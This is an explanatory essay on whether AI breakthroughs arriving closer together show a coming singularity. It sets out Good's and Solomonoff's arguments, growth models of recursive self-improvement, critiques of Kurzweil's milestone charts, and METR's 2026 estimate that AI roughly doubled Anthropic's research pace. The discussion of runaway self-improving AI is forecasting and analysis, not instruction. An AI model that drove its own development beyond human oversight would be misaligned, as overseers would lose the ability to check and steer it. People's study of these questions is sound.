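# Are AI surprises coming closer together, and would that be evidence of a singularity?

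## The claim and the ideas behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world too quickly and deeply for anyone to predict what comes next. Most accounts of how it might happen rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century and mostly concerned the future until 2026, when prominent figures in AI said the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). His rival Elon Musk had been arguing the same since January.

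Much of the claim's appeal comes from the pace of the news. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) asks whether the beginning of the singularity might look like six days in late November. That week, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859, after working on it with the company's model Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. A historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. Bauschard remarks that any one of these would have led the news a few years ago.

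Spelled out, the reasoning from such a week to a singularity has four steps:

1. Breakthroughs in AI are coming closer together.
2. Therefore AI progress is accelerating.
3. Therefore AI is speeding up its own development.
4. Therefore a singularity is near.

Each step of this argument can fail separately. If people count last month's results generously and have forgotten those of 2019, the gaps between surprises may seem to have shrunk when they haven't. Even if the gaps have shrunk, progress may not be faster. A company that runs one model on a thousand old problems can announce many answers in a short time, though the model hasn't improved.

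Progress can also speed up without AI causing it, because companies buy more chips and hire more researchers. Most of the famous results of 2026 are in mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself make the next model easier to train. Connecting these results to faster AI development takes a further argument. Patel (2026) tries to provide one in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reasoning from AI's record in fields with checkable answers to AI research itself, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

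Finally, AI can speed up its own development without causing a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a case where AI takes research along the same path humans would have taken, but ten times as fast. The world would get a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous in itself, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape.

The later steps can also hold without the earlier ones. Someone could measure the speed of research inside an AI company and conclude, without counting breakthroughs, that AI is accelerating its own development.

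### Breakthroughs and surprises

People who write about "AI surprises" often treat breakthroughs and surprises as the same thing. A breakthrough is a result that experts judge notable, whether or not anyone expected it. A surprise is an outcome that forecasters had given a low probability, or that came much earlier than they expected. The gap is the calendar time from one breakthrough to the next, or from one surprise to the next, so its length can depend on which of the two someone is counting.

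A breakthrough can arrive when expected. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The task horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, AI systems will be able to do several months of expert work by mid-2028. Such a system would be a breakthrough by almost any standard, but its arrival in mid-2028 would not surprise anyone who had taken the trend seriously.

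The reverse case occurred in November 2026, when a measurement surprised forecasters although no machine had proved a theorem or passed a new test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called this degree of AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). It was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a fast-moving scenario that several of the same forecasters had published in 2025, and they moved their forecasts earlier.

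How often surprises occur therefore depends on the forecasters as well as the technology, since forecasters who always guess too low will often be surprised. Breakthroughs avoid that problem but are awkward to count. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution against counting each of the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 as an independent, certified breakthrough.

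### Good's argument

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do more of that work. Ord applies the term to everything from laboratories where humans still do almost all the work to laboratories where they do none, whether the gains compound or fizzle out. Axios uses "full" recursive self-improvement for a stricter stage, in which AI can repeatedly help to build stronger successors with minimal human guidance, and reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached that stage. Because definitions differ, writers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

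An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress much faster than before. Chan and colleagues mean years of advances within months or less. The argument that self-improvement would lead to one comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI would leave human intelligence far behind in this way.

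In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the step that Good left implicit. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than anything humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, its successor can be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to the successor and to each machine after it. Chalmers notes that this assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He adds the condition that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop.

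Even if all of this is right, it implies a sequence of machines but not how quickly they would arrive. If each machine took twice as long to design as the one before, the sequence could go on forever, but progress would seem to be slowing to anyone living through it. (Good did expect the first machine before the end of the twentieth century.) Chalmers therefore separates the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, and either could happen without the other. He traces the argument for a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and suppose AI systems running on those computers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series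 fits within four years.

### Two senses of "singularity"

Strictly, a singularity is a date at which a growth curve would reach infinity, such as the end of the fourth year in Solomonoff's example. The term is also used loosely for a change so fast and so large that no one can predict what comes after it.

The loose sense of "singularity" came first in the literature on technology. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, and made superhuman intellect the essence of the idea. Chalmers uses the word for the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

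When Altman and Musk announce that the singularity is here, they must mean it in the loose sense, since no measure of AI has gone to infinity. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a singularity in the strict sense to actually happen. Researchers who use models that contain a singularity typically believe the model will stop fitting the world before the date it gives. The strict sense still matters for the argument about gaps, because shrinking intervals imply a date only in that sense.

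### How gaps behave under different kinds of growth

Growth in a measure of AI capability is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, and super-exponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the kind of super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. The table gives an example of each, all with a first doubling of 12 months. The middle example is super-exponential but never reaches infinity.

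| Doubling | Exponential: gap (total), months | Super-exponential, no infinity: gap (total), months | Hyperbolic: gap (total), months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 (12) | 12 (12) | 12 (12) |
| 2nd | 12 (24) | 6 (18) | 6 (18) |
| 3rd | 12 (36) | 4 (22) | 3 (21) |
| 4th | 12 (48) | 3 (25) | 1.5 (22.5) |
| 5th | 12 (60) | 2.4 (27.4) | 0.75 (23.25) |

The hyperbolic gaps halve each time, and their total approaches 24 months without passing it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before month 24, which is a singularity in the strict sense. In the middle example, the gaps also shrink towards zero (12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Ord stresses that many writers overlook this class of growth. His example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Its growth rate keeps rising,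 but there is still no singularity. The middle and hyperbolic examples have the same first two gaps, and their third gaps differ by one month.

These are gaps between doublings of a quantity, whereas the four-step inference starts from gaps between breakthroughs. The two match only if a breakthrough comes each time capability grows by the same *factor*. If a breakthrough comes each time capability rises by the same *amount*, the gaps shrink even under ordinary exponential growth with no self-improvement. For example, a capability that starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months reaches 2 after 12 months, 3 after about 19, 4 after 24 and 5 after about 28, so the gaps are 12, 7, 5 and 4 months.

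AI progress can also be accelerating on one reasonable scale and not on another. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. The same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### The standard model of the loop

To say when a feedback loop produces shrinking gaps, researchers borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. Chan and colleagues write $A$ for the quality of AI software and $E$ for research effort, and give the rate at which $A$ improves as

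$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how strongly extra effort raises progress. At $\lambda = 1$, twice the effort brings twice the progress; below 1 it brings less, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If effort stays constant and $\beta$ is above zero, each doubling of $A$ takes longer than the last. Growth in the number of human researchers can offset this, and progress then continues, or even accelerates, without any loop.

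The loop closes when AI supplies the effort. Suppose $A$ measures how efficiently AI systems run. Doubling $A$ then lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so that $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. Chan and colleagues extend the assumption to improvements that make systems more capable and not merely cheaper, and concede that this is potentially questionable. Putting $kA$ in place of $E$ gives

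$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}$$

Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of $A$ multiplies this rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so each doubling takes $(1/2)^{\lambda-\beta}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, the next two also take 12 months each. If $\lambda$ is larger by 1, they take 6 and 3 months. If $\lambda$ is smaller by a half, they take about 17 and 24 months, and the growth rate falls even though AI is doing all the research.

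The outcome therefore depends on whether $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, which is usually expressed as the returns ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$. When $r$ is above 1, the extra researchers that each improvement provides more than make up for the growing difficulty of the next one, and the model reaches infinity in a finite time. Li and colleagues give that time, from a starting level $A_0$, as $1/\big((\lambda-\beta)\,c\,A_0^{\lambda-\beta}\big)$. For gaps of 12, 6 and 3 months, this gives month 24, as in the table. Nobody knows $r$ for AI research with any precision, though Chan and colleagues put it above 1 in their central figures.

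The equation applies only if AI does all of the research, but humans still choose the goals and check the results. The equation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and in it every improvement feeds back at once, with no generation time (the time one turn of the loop takes). Chan and colleagues regard the infinity as a failure of the model, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They add that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 as AI progress meets physical limits.

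Some papers use the letter $r$ differently. Ord, for example, uses it for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's $r$ is 1.3. The two are easy to confuse because both cross 1 where $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, and they are nearly equal when $\beta$ is close to 1. In the sections that follow, $r$ means the returns ratio unless it refers to Ord's version.

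### Three views

Some writers, Bauschard among them, take the crowding together of breakthroughs as a sign that the singularity is already beginning. Others hold that AI is indeed speeding up its own development but look for the evidence in direct measurements of research speed, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where her case rests on METR's investigation of Anthropic. A third view is that frequent surprises come from growing effort and poor forecasts and need no runaway loop to explain them, which fits with the doubts about recursive self-improvement that Naam (2026) sets out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

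## The view that shrinking gaps announce a singularity

The oldest version of this view is von Neumann's remark about accelerating technology, which Ulam reported in *John von Neumann* (1958). In Ulam's paraphrase, human affairs "as we know them, could not continue" beyond the singularity. The remark mentions neither a date nor a machine that improves itself. It goes straight from the pace of change to a coming break, as people do now when AI news arrives quickly. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology, points to Ulam's wording that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity. He takes this as a strong hint that von Neumann was describing an illusion.

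The historian Henry Adams held a similar view before von Neumann. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904, derived a "Law of Acceleration", and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Solomonoff's model

Neither man explained why the gaps should keep shrinking, but Solomonoff (1985) did in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The series of two years, one year, six months and so on is a simplified form of his argument. It assumes that AI does all the research and that each doubling speeds up every researcher at once.

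Solomonoff's model has two equations. In them, $c$ is the size of the computer science community, counting both humans and machines, and $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The rate of spending on artificial researchers is $R$.

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Money buys machines, the machines join the research community, and the larger community makes computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more machines. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone doubled computing power per dollar every four years, which makes $A$ equal to $(\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.17. Once the machines match the human community, a doubling takes two years. Combining the equations gives

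$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}$$

Because the right-hand side grows with the square of $c$, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive $R$. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community ($R = 1$), Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the money it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.51 years away, less than five times as long as with $R = 1$.

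The gaps shrink more slowly in this model than in the simplified series. For $R = 0.1$, successive doublings of computing power per dollar take about 3.3, 2.3, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8 years. Each gap is roughly 30% shorter than the last, compared with 50% in the simplified series. This is because the company or government paying for the machines has to accumulate them over time, so doubling what a dollar buys doesn't double the number of machines already at work. The gaps still add up to a finite total of about 11 years.

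Solomonoff expected the starting conditions for the $R = 0.1$ case around 2025, when ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million and someone might spend $10 million a year on them. The infinity would then come in about 2036. He didn't take it literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that this one depended on computing costs continuing to fall through technologies nobody had discovered yet. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

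He also extended the idea from doublings to breakthroughs. He asked his readers to imagine the previous century's relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power, lasers, computers and a few other advances of that size all arriving in one year. Advances that had arrived roughly once a decade would arrive every five or six weeks.

This is the best theoretical support for the view, but Solomonoff assumed that AI was doing the research and derived faster breakthroughs from that. Concluding from faster breakthroughs that AI must be doing the research reverses his reasoning, and it works only if nothing else would have produced the same speedup.

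### What Vinge expected to see

Vinge is more useful on this point than most of his successors because in 1993 he listed symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. When he began writing, he could easily think of ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He added that he might just be losing his imagination as he got old. He also expected other creative people to find, as science fiction writers already had, that they could not imagine a future beyond the near term.

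Vinge's list doesn't include a run of breakthroughs at shrinking intervals. The closest item is the faster spread of ideas, which arguably makes people harder to surprise. Vinge expected a single surprise, at the end. He thought the notion of a singularity would become commonplace as the event came closer, "yet when it finally happens it may still be a great surprise". The trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

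Vinge also described what would happen if no singularity was coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work needed to keep improving it. Society would have very powerful machines and would probably think of the period as a golden age, but progress would end there. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has about four years left.

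### Kurzweil's law and his plot

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) charts the apparent acceleration and attributes it to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution, in which he includes technology, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives faster. DNA made brains possible, brains made technology possible, and engineers use computers to design better computers. Any one technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but another replaces it, and Kurzweil expects the succession as a whole to keep accelerating. He adds that people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to over a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005.

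Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" plots breakthroughs, rather than surprises, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. Life took two billion years to produce complex cells, while the World Wide Web came 14 years after the personal computer.

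At both ends of the line, the gap between an event and the next one is roughly half the first event's age. If that held exactly, there would be milestones 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago, and infinitely many more before today. The journalist Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, noticed this and asked why Kurzweil had put the singularity 40 years away when the chart seemed to put it in the immediate future. Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, generalised the point, arguing that the curve on this type of chart always shoots up "just about now", whenever someone draws it.

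Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a line can be extended into the future only if the time axis is linear. He writes that the milestone charts are meant to show only that there has been acceleration. So the chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" doesn't predict a date. His date of 2045 depends mainly on separate trends in computing power.

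Kurzweil also did not expect a singularity in the strict sense. He predicted double-exponential growth for information technology, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, and Ord confirms that such growth never reaches infinity. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past even though nothing there is infinite.

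Kurzweil's stated assumption is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Successive portions of 20 years' progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, would then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These times shrink more and more slowly, and their total grows without limit. One passage in the book has misled people about this. In it, Kurzweil counts the whole twentieth century as about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and predicts that the next 20 years' worth will take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven. Those figures are close to the first two calculated times, but they look like the start of a halving series. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L: Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continues the halving and finds that it soon becomes absurd.

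### Is the crowding an effect of memory?

Milestones can seem to come closer together because people list them from the present and remember recent events in more detail than old ones. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber presents both the case for convergence and this doubt about it in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He observes that the gap between major breakthroughs in computing has roughly halved each time. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Babbage's plans for a programmable computer came two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working computers a century after that, and the World Wide Web half a century later, in 1990. On this pattern, the next breakthrough was due by 2015, and the series should converge between 2030 and 2040. He then asks whether the pattern is "just a by-product of the way humans allocate memory space to past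 events". In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) suggests that people and history books give the same amount of space to successive periods that get exponentially longer going back in time.

Schmidhuber's rule can by itself make the gaps between inventions seem to shrink, even if inventions arrive at a steady rate. Suppose one invention appears every year for centuries, and all are equally important. A chronicler in 2026 follows the rule and keeps only one invention from each period, with each period twice as long as the next. Another chronicler did the same in 1926.

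| Age when the chronicler writes, years | Kept in 1926 | Kept in 2026 | Gap to the next, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1862 | 1962 | 32 |
| 32 | 1894 | 1994 | 16 |
| 16 | 1910 | 2010 | 8 |
| 8 | 1918 | 2018 | 4 |
| 4 | 1922 | 2022 | 2 |
| 2 | 1924 | 2024 | 1 |
| 1 | 1925 | 2025 | – |

The gaps in both lists halve each time, even though inventions came at a constant rate. The first list converges on 1926 and the second on 2026. Both would also form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, with each gap equal to half the event's age, roughly the same ratio as in his own milestones.

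Splitting recent advances into more milestones makes the gaps appear to shrink, just as forgetting older ones does. Kurzweil's chart uses one point for printing and the experimental method, which are more than a century apart, and another for the telephone, electricity and radio, but it gives the computer and the personal computer separate points. The computer scientist Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends came from connecting the dots between arbitrarily selected milestones.

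Kurzweil replies that the line doesn't depend on his choice of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found that the combined data showed the same acceleration, with disagreements between the lists only making the line thicker.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, partly because the lists weren't independent. Modis, who had collected them for two articles of his own, reports that he filled in the dates on one list himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that the other twelve lists heavily influenced both. One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others.

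Fifteen fully independent lists would be a good answer to Lanier, since their compilers' arbitrary choices would tend to cancel out. But if all fifteen compilers live around the year 2000, they all remember the 1990s better than the 1490s, and averaging their lists keeps that shared bias. The same bias could affect *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, which fits a hyperbola to Kurzweil's series and gets a singularity near 2029, then gets 2027 from a list that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently. The agreement is striking, but on a scale of four billion years, a date 24 years after Kurzweil's book is very hard to tell apart from the date of the book. A better test would use lists written in different centuries, to see whether the date of convergence depends on when the author lived. Another would fix the list of problems in advance and count how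 many of them are solved each year, as some of the systematic counts do.

Memory doesn't explain all of the acceleration. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth in population and in the economy sped up substantially over the last million years. Population estimates don't depend on what anyone considers a milestone, so the long-run acceleration is probably real. But the last few points on the chart are in doubt, and any forecast of a date depends heavily on them.

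Modis's forecasts show how uncertain the recent end of the milestone record is. He argued that milestones follow an S-curve and would soon begin to spread out. In 2006 he forecast the next one for 2033, 38 years after the internet milestone of 1995, whereas a continuing exponential trend put it in 2008. He later wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that he had seen none of the milestones expected under the exponential trend in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Someone else could have counted the deep learning results of those years. Then, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years ahead of his forecast, and moved the next one to about 2050–2052.

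Modis also accepts that milestones may only seem to crowd together, which would undermine his curve as much as Kurzweil's. He treats his main milestones as equally important and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next, so halving the gap doubles the added complexity by definition. If the short gaps are an effect of memory, so is the added complexity. Fisher and Severini add that an S-curve is as much an assumption as an exponential. They recall that Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72%, whereas in the United States it is now about 92%.

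### The claim in November 2026

The recent essays cover a period of days rather than the billions of years Kurzweil covered. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) follows Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for deflating exaggerated claims about quantum computing. Aaronson had friends over for dinner on 24 November, four days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The rival proofs in complexity theory had come out the night before. Before dessert, someone saw OpenAI's announcement that it had settled how fast a computer can multiply two large grids of numbers, and another OpenAI paper came out during dessert. Aaronson wrote that evening that the week was "very much like I would've always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity".

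The remark carries some weight because Aaronson had written in an earlier post, *The Singularity Is Far*, that he didn't share Kurzweil's technological optimism, and had complained that Kurzweil saw exponential curves everywhere. Still, he was comparing the week with how he had imagined a singularity would look and feel. He didn't measure a feedback loop, and a week of mathematics could feel the same without one.

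Herbst's subtitle refers to "twenty-six thousand years of waiting, answered or claimed in nineteen months". This figure must be the sum of the ages of many problems. It grows with the number of problems and their ages, and would be the same if the answers had come at steady intervals. Herbst also concedes that some of the answers are only claims, and that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the encryption on bank transfers easier to break.

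Bauschard makes the more explicit argument. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a decades-old partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and said plainly that this was not a proof. The proof came three months later, and Bauschard calls that gap "the real headline". From the week as a whole he infers that AI is producing new knowledge, that some of this knowledge goes into building better AI, and that this loop is what people have always meant by the singularity. He concedes that nobody had independently checked several of the results he cites, including six papers that a Google system had posted in a single day earlier in the autumn. He holds that his argument doesn't need all the results to be right.

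That concession barely weakens his argument, since the most important results stand. The choice of events is a bigger problem. Bauschard's six days include both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a historian's identification of the artist behind a sketchbook. The second is unlikely to be on anyone's list of milestones in 2050. His list splits events unevenly, as Kurzweil's chart does.

The objection from memory does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which cannot have been listed just because it was recent. Bauschard cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that for decades people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Nor does the objection apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI solved in September. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in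 2000. Before September, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, more than twenty years earlier. These two solutions came less than three months apart. This is much better evidence for a view based on shrinking gaps than any list drawn up afterwards, though it concerns very few events, all in mathematics.

The loop needs separate evidence. Among the results that have survived expert scrutiny, the one Bauschard connects most directly to AI is OpenAI's faster method of matrix multiplication, the basic operation in training and running models. OpenAI proved in October that the exponent, which sets how the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices, is at most 9/4, down from the previous record of about 2.37. But the exponent only describes what happens as matrices become very large, so it doesn't show whether the new method is faster at the sizes AI companies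 use, and therefore whether it has made the next model cheaper to build.

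## The view that self-improvement is under way and must be measured directly

An AI company can find out whether AI is speeding up its research without waiting for AI to prove a famous theorem. It knows what each of its models could do, how much computing power it used to train them and how many people worked on them, so it can compare this year's rate of improvement with last year's. Cotra and *AI 2027* argue from figures of this kind and predict an intelligence explosion soon.

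Direct measurement is difficult because the companies own the records and choose what to publish. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "about two" fit that number, but they give readers different impressions.

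### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the recent arguments rest on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The remaining details come from a summary on a small news site, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR researchers, based at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

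The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the historical rate, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

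A single, lasting doubling of speed would make progress faster, but progress would not keep accelerating, as in Ord's tenfold case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but not finding a bottleneck is weaker evidence than measuring a second doubling.

The estimate also depends on how one draws the trend. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the comparison. The choice of tasks could matter too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*,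 guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and multi-step tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He thinks the coding tasks matter more for a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index.

The estimated speed-up can depend heavily on where the new trend is taken to start. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that in an earlier assessment, of its model Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on where it placed the bend in the trend line. With few models after the bend, a single strong release can make the whole new trend look steeper. METR's longer period reduces this problem, but a year still contains only a modest number of models.

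### Is AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

One such cause could be a change in how companies build models. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, and it could have produced a burst of progress without help from AI. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes more than a year of them. Reasoning models can explain a further doubling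 after October 2025 only if the gains from the method were still growing.

Outsiders can't check the figure of 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra points out. Under their agreement Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR was free to give its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The analysis of bottlenecks went too, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

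Outsiders can check only part of even the published index. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The results for unreleased models count against that reading, but outsiders cannot run those models. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication would not have settled everything either.

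The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and has some reason to trust it. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it wasn't confirming what it already believed. METR was also willing to disagree publicly with Anthropic, its host. In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

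Anthropic could gain from looking fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it also had a reason to look slow, because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.

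### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra concludes in three steps that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that.

The first step separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on improvements in algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose software normally supplies a share $s$ of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For progress as a whole to double, software progress must speed up by a factor $m$, where

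$$s\,m + (1-s) = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

If software supplies half of normal progress, software progress has to be 3 times as fast. If it supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Software progress in turn needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so progress grows with the square root of researchers' effective speed. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast then requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more effort. She estimates that researchers would need to work roughly 10 times as fast overall, which she describes as each researcher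 living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

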